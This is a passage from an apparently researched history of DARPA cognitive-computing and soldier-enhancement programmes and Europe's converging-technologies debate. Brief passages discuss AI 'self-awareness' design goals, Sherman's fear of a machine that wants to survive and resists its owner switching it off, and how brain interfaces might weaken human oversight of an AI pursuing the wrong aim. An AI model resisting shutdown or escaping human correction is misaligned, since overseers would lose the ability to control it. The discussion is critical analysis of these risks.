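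The apparent drop between 2010 and 2011 is more misleading. The line fell from $144.2 million to $90.1 million, or 38 percent. But in the same budget DARPA opened a new $44.7 million line called Machine Intelligence, and $37.7 million of that was for machine reading and information-sharing work that the old line had funded. Adding this money back reduces the fall to 11 percent.

The 2005 plan was a weak standard of comparison because its figures for later years were DARPA's hopes, which Congress had not approved, and almost any programme would have fallen short of them. Actual spending rose until at least 2007 and then fell. The final figure for 2011 was $81.8 million, according to DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012). By then, DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) had reported that PAL was complete and that some robotics work had been transferred. The line received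 $15.8 million in 2014, and DARPA planned no funding for it after that, according to its *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015).

### Self-awareness as a design goal

The budget line included safety funding, all for reliability and security. In 2005 DARPA planned $9.8 million for "self-regenerative" systems, which would diagnose and repair themselves after a fault or an attack, and $6.1 million for "security-aware" systems, which would reason about their own weak points and explain them to operators. The $15.9 million total was nearly 11 percent of the line, a higher share than the nanotechnology initiative spent on studying the risks of tiny particles in the same year. This work was closely tied to the vision, because Brachman and Lemnios had made crashes and intruders their main argument for cognitive systems.

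DARPA's officials described autonomy as a benefit, promising "levels of autonomy far beyond those of today's systems" and survivability "with reduced human intervention". They valued it partly for cost, since a network that maintained itself would need fewer skilled administrators, and partly because a damaged system might have to recover during a battle.

They also listed "facilities for self-awareness" among the features of the new machines. Brad Sherman said he had urged DARPA to avoid this property. Sherman feared a machine that wanted to survive, whereas DARPA mostly meant software that kept track of its own state, as a car does when it warns of low oil pressure. But the two meanings overlap in a system that can also reconfigure itself, defend itself against interference and keep running without people. Such a system would need a reliable way to distinguish an attacker trying to disable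 it from an owner trying to switch it off.

DARPA's 2005 mission statements for the line and its three projects do not mention loss of control. Some of the planned research came close to the subject. Software for coordinating military units was supposed to keep its decisions "within the scope of authorization", and PAL's engineers were to verify that the assistant had understood its user's purpose. In 2007 DARPA argued that an autonomous military system must recognise when its actions "may no longer be appropriate" given its operator's intent. This work could have helped people keep control of more capable machines, but DARPA wanted it to make the machines better at their jobs. It did not ask what would happen if a system understood its operator's intent and pursued something else.

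DARPA's wording became more modest over time. In February 2008 it dropped both "self-awareness" and the claim that the systems would "know what they are doing" from the line's main description. It had already renamed one programme from "Self-Aware Collective Systems" to "Self-Sufficient Collective Systems". DARPA gave no reason for either change, but safety was probably not the motive, since its ambitions for the technology did not shrink in the same way. In February 2010 it planned to explore reasoning "directed by multiple instincts and drives" the following year, and to let a robot with a simulated brain make decisions using "internal value systems". Both plans came closer to what Sherman feared, but DARPA attached no safety research to either. It dropped the item on instincts and drives from the next year's document.

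### What outlived the vision

In February 2010, DARPA described cognitive computing as a past approach to AI. Its justification for the new Machine Intelligence line, in the *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010), included a short history of the field. According to that history, researchers had started with rules and symbols, then modelled the field on human intelligence, and had recently found "a more powerful approach" that added statistics and enormous collections of data.

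This was a good forecast, though DARPA expected the new approach to combine statistics with the older methods. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin with deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many examples. Later systems grew mainly through more data and computing power. Their designers did not build separate modules for reacting, deliberating and reflecting, and borrowed only a few general ideas from neuroscience. Of the three reasons Brachman and Lemnios gave for optimism in 2002, the growth of computing power proved far more important than the new models of the brain.

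DARPA had nevertheless funded some early work on deep learning, the approach that won. In the ground-robot programme, a New York University team led by Yann LeCun used a convolutional network, a neural network suited to images, to judge distant terrain. In 2008 DARPA's planners wanted a single general-purpose algorithm that could discover the structure of its surroundings without prior knowledge. Soon afterwards the agency began a small programme called Deep Learning, which supported LeCun's group and Andrew Ng's at Stanford. Both groups had other sponsors, and the Toronto team relied mainly on Canadian funding, so DARPA's contribution was modest.

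The vision steered research for several years. It led to a large programme on learning assistants, in which many laboratories had to show that their systems improved with use. Much of its lasting influence came through people and working methods. Testing every team's software on identical robots became a common way to run a robotics programme. David Gunning, who had managed PAL, returned to DARPA and in 2017 started a programme on AI systems that can explain their decisions, an ability Brachman had originally required.

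The latest date Brachman gave for achieving Licklider's partnership between people and computers was 2026. AI assistants can now hold a conversation, write programs and work through long tasks, which is close to what he described. Results are more mixed for reflection, the ability he valued most. A language model can notice a mistake partway through a problem and start again. It can also explain its reasoning on request, but researchers have repeatedly found that such explanations may leave out what determined the answer.

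## Military programmes to enhance soldiers, 2001 to 2026

While DARPA's computing office worked on machines that could think, its Defense Sciences Office tried to enhance the soldiers who would use them. Michael Goldblatt, who ran that office, wrote the chapter on DARPA's human-performance programmes in the 2002 converging-technologies report. He argued that military technology had improved so much that people's physical and mental limits now constrained what a force could do. In a report quoted in Government Executive's *Defense research agency seeks to create supersoldiers* (2003), DARPA wrote more bluntly that "the human is becoming the weakest link."

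Goldblatt had joined DARPA in 1999 from McDonald's, where he was science and technology officer. His programmes included Continuous Assisted Performance, Augmented Cognition and Brain-Machine Interface, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s Push to Program Soldiers’ Brains* (2018). Vice President Dick Cheney saw a presentation of DARPA's "super-soldier" work in the summer of 2001, months before the workshop that led to the 2002 report. Goldblatt was therefore mostly describing work already under way, which the report cannot have steered. Defense One's *Engineering Humans for War* (2015) gives a different origin for DARPA's interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials learned how large its biological-weapons programme had been. DARPA hired biologists in response and later became interested in soldiers' bodies as well.

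The Continuous Assisted Performance programme was meant to let soldiers go without sleep for up to a week. Researchers with DARPA funding gave a drug called CX717 to sleep-deprived monkeys and restored much of their performance, but a later trial in people found no such benefit. A separate programme spent about $50 million on powered exoskeletons. Engineers built suits that could carry heavy loads, but they could not power them for a long patrol. US Special Operations Command began developing its own armoured suit in 2013 and ended the project in 2019 without producing one that soldiers could wear in combat. These efforts gave robotics laboratories money and working prototypes but produced very little that the infantry could use.

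### A computer that watches its user

Augmented Cognition had the closest connection to AI. DARPA hoped it would eventually let one person do the job of three. The system worked in a loop:

1. Sensors record signals from the user, such as electrical activity at the scalp (EEG), heartbeat, pupil size or pressure on the mouse.
2. Software converts the signals into a "gauge", an estimate of how heavily the task is loading an ability such as attention or short-term memory.
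3. When the gauge passes a limit, the computer changes what it shows or does. It may hold back routine messages, read a warning aloud instead of displaying it, or take over a minor task.
4. When the load falls, the computer returns to normal.

DARPA first had to test whether the gauges worked. *Overview of the DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment*, by St. John, Kobus and colleagues, describes a test of 20 gauges from 11 research groups. Volunteers played a simplified naval air-defence game in which they watched 6 to 24 aircraft and decided which to warn or attack. In some rounds they also had to remember spoken information. Eleven of the 20 gauges responded to changes in workload.

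Testing 20 gauges against three kinds of workload would produce about three positive results by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold, so luck does not explain the outcome. But some of the success may have been trivial. A gauge based on mouse clicks was among the most consistent, and players have to click more when they have more aircraft to deal with. The gauges of arousal, which used heartbeat and sweating, detected nothing. St. John and colleagues suggested that the game may not have been stressful enough because it had no serious penalty for mistakes.

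In the second phase, four companies built complete systems. Morrison, Kobus and Brown (2006), in *DARPA Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress*, reported these gains:

| Team | User | Ability under strain | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeywell | Foot soldier | Attention | 380% |
| DaimlerChrysler | Armoured-vehicle driver | Taking in sounds and sights | 108% for sound, 72% for sight |
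| Lockheed Martin | Officer assigning Tomahawk missiles to targets | Working memory | 642% |
| Boeing | Operator of several drones | Combining information and planning | 241% |

Lockheed Martin's 642 percent increase means that operators scored about 7.4 times as high at reassigning missiles when they had help. A warship would not necessarily fight 7.4 times as well. The same gain is also a larger percentage when the starting score is low, as it is likely to be when engineers choose a task that overwhelms people. Honeywell's team did have a realistic problem in mind. Dorneich, Mathan and colleagues (2005) expected the volume of messages in a networked army to overwhelm individual soldiers.

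A more serious doubt is whether sensing the user's state caused the gains. Morrison and colleagues admitted that in several cases they could not tell whether performance rose for that reason or because the computer had better automation and a better display. A fair comparison would give other users the same help at random moments, or let them ask for it with a button. The testers of DARPA's learning assistant, PAL, made a similar comparison when they switched off its learning. Without such a comparison, the second-phase results do not show that the computer needed to monitor users' brains.

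The equipment was also far from ready for battlefield use. Fitting the sensors took about an hour per person, and some gauges needed up to 45 minutes of calibration before each session. Muscle movements interfered with the brain signals, which would be a serious problem for a soldier on foot. For roughly one participant in five, the relevant brain rhythms fell outside the range of the preset filters. The signals also seemed to drift, sometimes within 40 minutes. Morrison and colleagues nevertheless called the phase "an unqualified success". It had met DARPA's numerical goals, but that description is hard to reconcile with the problems they listed.

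In 2007, Honeywell tested the system in an Army field exercise, where it recorded a squad leader's EEG and classified his workload correctly more than 80 percent of the time. That was good progress in interpreting the signal, but a commander would also need to know which classifications were wrong. Army researchers then shifted their focus from operations to training, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. In training, errors do less harm because instructors can compare the sensor record with a video afterwards.

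The budget item that contained Augmented Cognition and one related programme received $21.2 million in 2004, and DARPA planned to cut it to $12.1 million in 2006 and to nothing in 2007. DARPA had published that plan by February 2005, before the second-phase report, so it did not end the funding in response to the results.

### What a small gain is worth in battle

In 2008 JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the US government, gave the Pentagon a sceptical study of human enhancement. Officials had asked whether an enemy could threaten the United States by enhancing its troops. Williams (2008), in *Human Performance*, reported that JASON found no serious immediate threat and that popular ideas about enhancement went far beyond what the technology could do.

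JASON's central argument used a model of combat that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. Suppose force A fights force B, where *A* and *B* are the numbers of troops and *a* and *b* are the effectiveness of each soldier. Each side loses troops at a rate that depends on the size and skill of the other:

dA/dt = −bB  and  dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. If A wins by destroying B, the share of its own troops that A loses is

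1 − √(1 − bB²/aA²)

which is close to half of bB²/aA² when A is much the stronger side. Take two forces of equal size in which A's soldiers are four times as effective. A wins and loses 13.4 percent of its troops. If its advantage falls by 5 percent, to 3.8, it loses about 14.2 percent. Numbers count for more than skill because the formula squares them, so an army could match a 16 percent improvement in its soldiers by adding about 8 percent more of them.

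JASON thought people overestimated the military value of small improvements in performance because of how much they matter in sport. Olympic athletes come from the extreme end of the population, where rivals are almost equal and a tiny improvement is enough to overtake many of them. This allowed East Germany to use drugs to compete with countries ten times its size. Some members of the US special forces saw themselves as the military's Olympians, but JASON rejected the comparison because special forces rarely fight opponents as elite as themselves.

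JASON's argument is sound for an army that expects to win comfortably but weaker for an even fight. In Lanchester's model, two sides of equal size and skill destroy each other, but if one side has a 5 percent advantage in skill, it wins with about 22 percent of its troops alive. JASON limited its claim to a force that means to win with acceptable losses. That condition suited the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan better than it would suit a war between great powers.

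JASON's one exception was sleep. In its model, soldiers who needed six hours a night instead of eight would suffer 23 percent fewer casualties. Soldiers who needed only about two hours would suffer roughly half as many, and an enemy would need 40 percent more troops to compensate. Nobody knew how to reduce the need for sleep, since scientists did not know why people need it.

JASON also warned against relying on laboratory scores. In one experiment, 68 trainees in the Navy's special forces took caffeine or a placebo after 72 hours of hard training with almost no sleep. By then, the share of rifle targets they missed had risen from about 3 percent to 35 percent. Caffeine clearly improved their alertness and reaction times but only slightly improved their shooting. Laboratory gains like those reported for Augmented Cognition might shrink in the same way.

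In the JASON study, Williams advised the Pentagon to keep its own human-performance researchers, follow sleep research closely and train analysts to judge scientific claims. The study warned in particular that "significant" results could mislead, because statisticians use the word for any effect that is unlikely to be due to chance, however small. Its most practical recommendation was to test the food supplements that soldiers bought locally, in case an enemy had poisoned them.

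JASON found that brain–computer interfaces using EEG could carry only tens of bits a minute, far less than a hand on a keyboard. It saw an interesting test case in a DARPA plan for binoculars that would detect a soldier's unconscious recognition of a threat. In 2012 DARPA announced that the system's cameras and software gave 810 false alarms an hour by themselves, but only five when a person wearing an EEG cap checked the images. This was better than JASON might have expected, but the figures compare the system with and without a person, so they do not show that the cap was better than having the person press a button.

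### From monkeys to patients

In 2000 a team led by Miguel Nicolelis at Duke University recorded signals from electrodes implanted in a monkey's brain and used them to move mechanical arms, one of them about 600 miles away. DARPA then divided about $24 million among six laboratories through its Brain-Machine Interface programme. By 2003 Nicolelis's monkeys could reach and grasp with a robot arm while watching the result on a screen. The first well-known human trial began in 2004, when surgeons at a separate project, BrainGate, implanted electrodes in Matthew Nagle, who was paralysed from the neck down. He learned to move a cursor and to open and close an artificial hand.

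DARPA's best-known medical programme, Revolutionizing Prosthetics, started in 2006. Geoffrey Ling, an Army neurologist, managed the programme, which aimed to build an artificial arm that worked nearly as well as a natural one. The company DEKA received an initial $18 million and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory about $30 million. Total spending eventually passed $100 million.

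US regulators approved DEKA's arm for sale in 2014. Users control it mainly with muscle signals or foot movements, so it does not need a brain implant. The implant work led to demonstrations. In 2012 Jan Scheuermann, a paralysed woman in Pittsburgh, used two small electrode arrays in her brain to feed herself chocolate with a robot arm. She later used them to fly an F-35 in a simulator. Surgeons removed the implants in 2014.

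DARPA also funded research on memory. At an agency event in 2015, Ling described an experiment with rats trained to press levers in a complicated sequence to get water. Researchers recorded the firing patterns in their brains and played them into the brains of less-trained rats. Ling said this cut the learning time "from eight weeks down to seconds", though many scientists questioned this simple interpretation. In later experiments with epilepsy patients, who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, researchers recorded brain activity and used electrical stimulation to support recall, but did not transfer memories between people. They reported gains of about 15 percent on word lists in one study and about 35 percent on pictures in another.

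Doug Weber, a neural engineer who had managed programmes for DARPA, told Defense One that he doubted it ever would. Implants damage tissue and eventually fail, and the brain spreads information so widely that nobody can copy a memory like a computer file. Weber instead started a more modest programme that was openly about enhancement. It was meant to test whether stimulating a nerve in the neck helps people learn languages or marksmanship.

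### Why DARPA turned to medicine

Between 2002 and 2015, DARPA's public account of this research shifted from making soldiers stronger to treating injured ones. Defense One attributes the change to bad publicity. Congress and the press had attacked DARPA in 2003 over its surveillance projects, and the dispute drew attention to its work on joining minds and machines. Officials recast that work as health care, which hardly anyone would oppose. Moreno wrote in *DARPA on Your Mind* (2004) that people who worry that the Pentagon is interfering with their brains risk being called "a nut", but he thought the idea "not so far-fetched".

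The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq are a simpler explanation. By 2006 hundreds of American soldiers had lost limbs, and Ling had treated casualties himself. There were also medical motives from the start. The journalist Joel Garreau reports in *Be All You Can Be*, a chapter of a book on human enhancement, that Goldblatt's main inspiration was his daughter, who used a wheelchair and might one day control machines with her thoughts.

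The risk of surgery probably explains most of the pattern, since an ethics board that approves an implant for a paralysed patient has little reason to approve one for a healthy pilot. The programmes without surgery support this explanation. Augmented Cognition used healthy volunteers throughout, and Weber's nerve-stimulation programme returned to enhancement as soon as a milder method was available. Publicity seems to have had more effect on how DARPA described its research than on whom it could operate on.

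DARPA still held the larger ambition in 2015, when one of its programme managers spoke of freeing the mind "from the limitations of even healthy bodies". That year Ling told Scientific American that people would control robots and aircraft by thought, and predicted astonishing progress within 20 years (*Pentagon Gambles on Brain Implants, Bionic Limbs and Combat Exoskeletons*).

### The BRAIN Initiative

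President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative in April 2013 with about $110 million for its first year. DARPA was to provide $50 million, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) $40 million and NSF $20 million. Much of NIH's first contribution came from existing funds, so some of the early money was relabelled, but the later money was largely new. NIH's spending on the initiative rose to $680 million in fiscal 2023, helped by a law that guaranteed part of the funding for ten years, then fell to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025.

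DARPA used its share for medical programmes, including up to $70 million for implants to treat psychiatric illness and nearly $40 million for restoring memory after brain injury. In 2017 it added $65 million for a much faster interface, intended eventually to record from a million neurons at once. Paradromics, one of the companies it funded, has since begun testing its implant in people. DARPA influenced research in this area, mostly on electrodes and medical devices. AI researchers gained a new use for their learning methods but received little of the funding.

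The Obama administration's brain initiative resembles the Human Cognome Project of the 2002 report but does not seem to derive from it. Both proposals took the Human Genome Project as their model, which could explain the resemblance. The case that the brain initiative drew on the National Nanotechnology Initiative is stronger. Thomas Kalil, who promoted the brain initiative inside the White House, had helped to create the nanotechnology initiative under President Clinton, and he knew how to turn a set of measuring tools into a presidential programme.

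### Keeping pace with machines

In 2018 DARPA announced the Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme, or N3, to develop a wearable device for healthy service members that could both read from and write to the brain. The target was 16 separate channels in a piece of tissue about the size of a small pea, with a delay of no more than 50 milliseconds. DARPA awarded six teams contracts in 2019, several worth up to about $20 million each. The teams tried light, ultrasound and magnetic fields, and Battelle's team planned to put tiny magnetic particles into the brain without surgery. Some teams had encouraging results in animals, but none appears to have demonstrated the full two-way device in a healthy person.

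Al Emondi, N3's manager, argued that AI, drones and cyberattacks might make future conflicts too fast for people to manage with existing technology, and that a direct link to the brain would help them keep up. Goldblatt had made a similar argument in 2002, describing humans as the "weakest link", but AI now made it more urgent.

British and German defence planners argued in *Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm* (2021) that future wars would favour whoever combined people and machines best. They called augmentation "the binding agent" between the two. By "augmentation" they meant any technology that improves human performance, including drugs and genetic changes, so the term covers what other writers call enhancement. They wanted planners to think of the person as a platform, like a ship or an aircraft. They suggested that governments might sometimes have a moral obligation to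 enhance people, for example to protect them from new threats. The document was an invitation to start planning and had no research budget.

NATO published a summary of its first strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement in April 2024. Its members agreed to develop these technologies responsibly and to defend themselves against hostile uses. The strategy did not create a large research fund. DIANA, NATO's accelerator for start-ups, included human health and performance among its themes for 2025, with first grants of €100,000. That is enough to help a start-up build a prototype, but not to develop a new kind of brain interface.

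Davis, Dajee and Bhayana (2025) made the most urgent recent appeal in *Augmentation Nation*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center. They argued that the United States leads in the basic science but spreads its work across too many agencies, while China and Russia move faster with fewer ethical limits. They warned that "delay is decline" and proposed a National Human Augmentation Initiative under the White House.

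The brief's evidence of American weakness is thin. Much of it is reports of what rivals intend, with little on what any enhanced unit can do. The brief cites the Chinese scientist who edited the genes of human embryos in 2018 as a sign that China is permissive. It mentions that the government condemned him, but a Chinese court also sent him to prison. JASON's advice to have trained analysts check such claims still applies. The brief also counts AI decision-support systems, stimulant drugs and brain implants as cognitive augmentation. Under a definition that broad, officials could relabel a large part of military AI spending as human enhancement.

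Much of the recent money has gone to equipment that does not alter the body. DARPA still funds biological work, such as an implant to reset a traveller's body clock. It awarded a team led by Northwestern University up to $33 million for the implant in 2021. The same year, DARPA began developing AI assistants that use video from a headset to guide the wearer through tasks such as repairs or first aid. The Army's contract with Microsoft for combat goggles had a ceiling of almost $22 billion over ten years, about 200 times the cost of DARPA's prosthetic arms, though the Army spent only a fraction of the ceiling. Soldiers who tested the goggles in 2022 complained of headaches and nausea. The company Anduril took over the project in 2025.

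### Consent and control

The safety concerns in these programmes and plans are mostly about harm to soldiers, either from the technology itself or from pressure to accept it. US law generally requires consent before the military gives troops an experimental drug, but the President can waive that requirement. Davis and colleagues want allies to ban non-consensual enhancement and heritable changes, and want systems to be reversible.

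Some money has gone towards addressing these concerns. The Arizona State team in Weber's programme employed an ethicist, and NIH has funded research on the ethics of brain technology as part of the BRAIN Initiative. The sums were small compared with the cost of the devices.

Control of the machine partner gets much less attention. The Pentagon has a separate directive on autonomous weapons, which requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The experiments give reasons to doubt enhancement planners' usual assumption that a better connection to the machine will make such judgement easier. An Augmented Cognition system controls which messages an overloaded soldier sees. If its gauge is wrong, it may hold back a message that would have led the soldier to stop an attack. Morrison and colleagues warned that performance could suffer if users did not understand why the system stepped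 in or stopped, and that users unaware that a sensor had failed might come to see the system as unstable.

To notice when an AI system is pursuing the wrong aim, a person needs a source of information and a state of mind that the system does not control. A two-way brain interface, which can write to the brain as well as read from it, could weaken both even if it passed every medical test. N3's published goals did not include showing that a user could still detect and overrule a faulty AI system.

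A faster connection would not necessarily give people more time to think. N3's engineers were aiming for a delay of 50 milliseconds, but an operator who needs ten seconds to decide whether a vehicle is carrying civilians would still need nearly ten seconds.

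## Europe's alternative and its brain and robotics funding, 2004 to 2023

In June 2003 the European Commission, which runs the European Union's research programmes, announced plans for an expert group on questions raised by the American converging-technologies report. The group's 25 members included a nanochemist, a neurobiologist, several philosophers and a peace researcher. They met four times in the first half of 2004, and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann wrote up their conclusions in *Converging Technologies*. Nordmann (2004) accepted that nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science could strengthen one another, but argued against making individual enhancement their common purpose.

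The American editors had presented convergence as a process already under way. The Europeans defined converging technologies as fields that help each other reach a shared goal, which meant that someone had to choose the goal first. Improving human performance was one possible goal, and a Norwegian researcher proposed another, improving waters for salmon.

Nordmann (2007) later summed up each approach as a creed in *Knots and Strands*. The American one was "We need technological innovation to realize human potential", and the European one was "We need social innovation to realize technological potential."

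Some of this difference was political. The Commission had already asked the group for a distinctly European approach that would stop treating individual performance as the only measure of success. In *European Experiments* (2009), Nordmann describes how officials used research policy to work out what Europe stood for while the Union was failing to agree on a constitution or prevent the Iraq war. Contrasting Europe with the United States helped them do this.

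### The case against enhancement as a goal

The group doubted that enhancement would work as promised. Nordmann wrote that some visions of convergence underestimated the complexity of thinking, and he illustrated this with a short science fiction story in which brain implants that give access to expert knowledge go on sale. After two years, 5 percent of the implants have never worked and another 5 percent of users have lost access to theirs. Half of the remaining users have to close their eyes and concentrate to use the device, and a few people suffer brain damage. Meanwhile, another company has been selling a voice-controlled wristband that does the same things, and the implants fail commercially. The story has proved more accurate than the American forecast of fast brain links, since people now get such services from phones and watches.

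The group also made an economic argument, based on a brain-controlled artificial hand under development at Lund University in Sweden. A company that sells the hand as an ordinary product will not find enough customers among disabled people, so it will look for buyers in the military, entertainment and enhancement markets. A public health service can instead provide the hand as part of a long course of fitting and training for each patient. The jobs and income then come from the care, so nobody needs to sell hands to healthy people. The argument was perceptive about how a medical device can turn into an enhancement product, but it assumes that health services will pay for expensive individual treatment.

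Public opinion was a further reason. The group imagined four versions of Europe in 2020, which differed in how much people resisted new technology and how highly they valued economic growth. Research on health, education and information networks had support in all four. Research on energy and the environment also stayed important but was more disputed. Enhancement seemed likely to cause the most controversy. The group recommended starting with the five safer subjects and suggested three sample projects, on language processing, on obesity, and on buildings that generate energy and recycle waste.

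Language processing was the closest of these to AI. Nordmann wrote that Europe led the world in the field and that better translation would help a continent with so many languages. AI systems now translate well between the major European languages, though American and Chinese companies built most of the leading models.

### Engineering for the mind

The group's best-known distinction was between engineering "of" the mind and engineering "for" the mind. The first changes the brain itself, for example with an implant. The second changes the surroundings and tools people use to think, such as software that presents information in a form suited to human reasoning. Nordmann recommended the second approach for Europe, and a matching one for the body, based on health monitoring and medical care.

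Engineering for the mind closely resembles the augmentation that Licklider and Engelbart proposed in the 1960s. It avoids surgery and lets people stop using the tool. Nordmann admitted that it makes the mind a target of design, as engineering of the mind does, because new tools such as video games also change how people think. He warned that people might hand over "more and more of their freedom and responsibility" to machines whether or not anyone altered their brains. The distinction therefore deals well with bodily harm but leaves open how people should supervise a machine that makes their decisions.

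### Ethics and military research

The group made 16 recommendations. It wanted a permanent observatory to follow converging technologies and their social effects, social scientists working alongside engineers from the start of projects, and a wider remit for the panels that review the ethics of European research proposals. It also recommended developing design rules that could lead to an international code of good conduct. None of these came with a sum of money, and the observatory does not appear to have opened.

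The group asked for "a strict line" between military ambitions and European work on convergence. It feared autonomous fighting robots, weapons aimed at people with particular genes, and drugs or devices that alter soldiers' bodies before the public has discussed them. It wanted treaties to limit military robots and non-medical changes to the body, though it supported research on defences against biological weapons and cyberattacks.

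The European Union kept its main research programmes civilian, but in 2021 it opened a separate European Defence Fund with nearly €8 billion for seven years. The fund cannot support lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over strikes on people. This restriction is binding, unlike the 2004 recommendations, but the fund also ended the Union's general reluctance to pay for military research.

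Nordmann came closer to discussing loss of control than the American editors had. He described weapons that, once launched, might be unable to accept human input on whether to kill. He also asked, about technology hidden throughout people's surroundings, "by whom can it be switched off?" He worried mainly that nobody would notice the system or know who was responsible for it, and he did not discuss machines that form their own aims.

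### The dispute over remote futures

Three years later, in *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) attacked much of the ethical debate that visions of enhancement had produced, arguing that supporters and opponents alike constructed an implausible future and then judged it.

He criticized a common form of argument. An ethicist begins, "If engineers can build a chip that reads thoughts, then employers will be able to spy on their staff," and then asks how society should protect workers. By the end, the ethicist has dropped the "if", and the problem seems to be on its way. The mistake gets worse when an argument depends on several conditions. Suppose the chip must be possible, safe enough for healthy people and cheap enough for employers, and each condition has an even chance given the ones before it. The scenario then has a one in eight chance of happening, but discussing its consequences can make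 it feel almost certain.

The physicist Richard Jones quotes another of Nordmann's objections in *Against nanoethics*, a post on Jones's blog Soft Machines. Nordmann called ethical concern "a scarce resource" and argued that present developments need it more than distant possibilities do. For example, a committee that spends its year discussing immortality has less time to discuss the privacy of medical records.

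In *Knots and Strands*, Nordmann added that ethicists can lend credibility to the visions they examine. Promoters of nanotechnology invited ethicists to study its social effects on the principle that "if it has social impact, it must be real." This fits the sociology of expectations and suggests that a programme's ethics budget may partly serve to promote the programme.

Roache argued in one of the main replies, *Ethics, speculation, and values* (2008), that a ban on overly speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. A dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980 strengthens her case. Early in a technology's development, people can change its course easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and users depend on it, and change is expensive.

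George Khushf, a philosopher at the University of South Carolina who wrote for both sides of the Atlantic debate, also wanted ethicists to work with scientists while research was still taking shape. He thought that several fields advancing together would change too quickly for ethicists who waited for finished products. He distinguished familiar enhancements, such as stimulant drugs, from more radical ones that existing ethical debates could not address. Khushf and Nordmann agreed on working closely with laboratories, but Khushf was more willing to base ethical questions on long-term visions.

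Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick who took part in an EU-funded project on convergence, was much more favourable to enhancement itself. He and Veronika Lipińska later defended a "proactionary" principle, under which people may take risks with their own bodies and the state compensates those who are harmed. Fuller thinks discussing distant possibilities is useful even when the forecasts fail, because it prepares people to live with change. Nordmann would object to that preparation because it gets people used to a future that nobody has shown to be likely or desirable.

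Others sought a proper role for speculation. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, an article mainly about computing, defends it as a way to reveal values and questions that people would otherwise miss. Grunwald suggested treating the most remote scenarios as exploratory philosophy, separate from the applied ethics meant to guide decisions. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, warned that judging all ethical research by its practical impact could wrongly exclude speculative research.

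Nordmann was right about many of the examples of the time. Memory implants for healthy people are still remote, while the privacy of health data has become an everyday problem. But his test works badly when a remote possibility becomes real sooner than most people expect. In 2007 most ethicists would have considered losing control of very capable AI an incredible future, and AI companies now treat it as a practical problem. A sensible compromise is to give unlikely but very serious possibilities a small, steady share of attention and to say each time that they are hypothetical.

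### Heaven and Hell in the European Parliament

The European Parliament had already tried to find such a balance. Its technology-assessment panel commissioned a study and held a workshop in June 2006. In *Technology Assessment on Converging Technologies*, Berloznik, Casert and colleagues (2006) described a debate between a "Heaven" scenario, in which people merge with machines and overcome ageing, and a "Hell" scenario, in which technology destroys or enslaves them. They listed human enhancement and technologies "getting out of control" as the two most delicate issues.

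The Parliament's advisers thought the extreme scenarios had some value as an early warning and drew politicians' attention to the moral questions. But in their view, both sides assumed exponential progress, while actual research was "much more mundane" than the roadmaps written in an "endless search for subsidies". The advisers thus accepted a good part of the relabelling argument. They still wanted an immediate public debate, because current research would shape later technology.

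James Hughes, director of the World Transhumanist Association, told the workshop that Europe would have to adopt enhancement once Asian economies did. Josephine Green, a director at the electronics company Philips, wanted Europe to concentrate on energy and sustainability instead. Dorette Corbey, the Dutch member of the Parliament who chaired the workshop, concluded that most of the experts rejected both extremes and wanted more public involvement. She left the panel with questions for later study, including how far anyone could contain the technologies, but the workshop provided no research money for them.

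### What the convergence label paid for

The European Union pays for much of its research through multi-year budgets called Framework Programmes. The Sixth began funding projects in 2003, and the Seventh ran from 2007 to 2013. CONTECS, a project under the Sixth, examined how far the idea of convergence had spread into policy and laboratories. Andler, Barthelmé and colleagues (2008) reported its results in *Converging Technologies and their impact on the Social Sciences and Humanities*.

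The CONTECS project found that the Commission had adopted the idea of converging technologies more forcefully than any other public body. The Commission had made "converging sciences and technologies" a central concept in its nanotechnology funding, and the term appeared in plans for the Seventh Framework Programme's work on nanotechnology and computing. But CONTECS judged that the projects in progress did not yet adequately reflect the importance officials gave the concept. The Commission also funded foresight exercises and social research under the same label, including CONTECS itself.

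The *Final Report Summary* published on CORDIS, the EU's research database, notes that people came to see the 2004 proposals as the official European approach, but that some Commission staff promoted ideas that had little to do with those proposals.

To compare the visions with actual research, the CONTECS team collected more than 100 fields in which somebody had claimed or predicted convergence, and sorted them into eight areas. They then read scientific reviews and interviewed researchers. The gap between the visions and the research was widest for enhancing the brain, enhancing the body and designing new organisms. It was narrower for areas such as sensors, pattern recognition, and robots and intelligent software. This was a good forecast, since AI programs for recognising images and speech improved greatly over the next decade and brain enhancement did not.

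The interviews supported Coenen's finding that fields were really combining but few of the scientists involved used the term. Some told the team that they paid lip service to it to get funding and otherwise ignored it. Andler and colleagues warned against treating these answers as final, because an idea may guide researchers without their noticing. A French interviewee said that physicists had invented the related label "nanoscience" to get the kind of money that biologists had received for the genome project.

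In 2004 Nordmann predicted that convergence funding would be hard to measure, because anyone could produce impressive figures through "creative key wording and re-labelling of ongoing research". He proposed judging each programme against its own goals instead, but this would have required a separate convergence programme, which the Commission never created.

### Cognitive systems and robots

The Commission funded research on intelligent machines through the information technology part of its Framework Programmes. In December 2002, a year before the expert group formed, officials published a call for research on "cognitive systems", with a budget of about €25 million. They wanted machines with bodies that could perceive and understand their surroundings, act in them and develop towards human-like performance at particular tasks. The call grew out of earlier European work on computer vision.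 In the United States, DARPA had adopted the same term that year.

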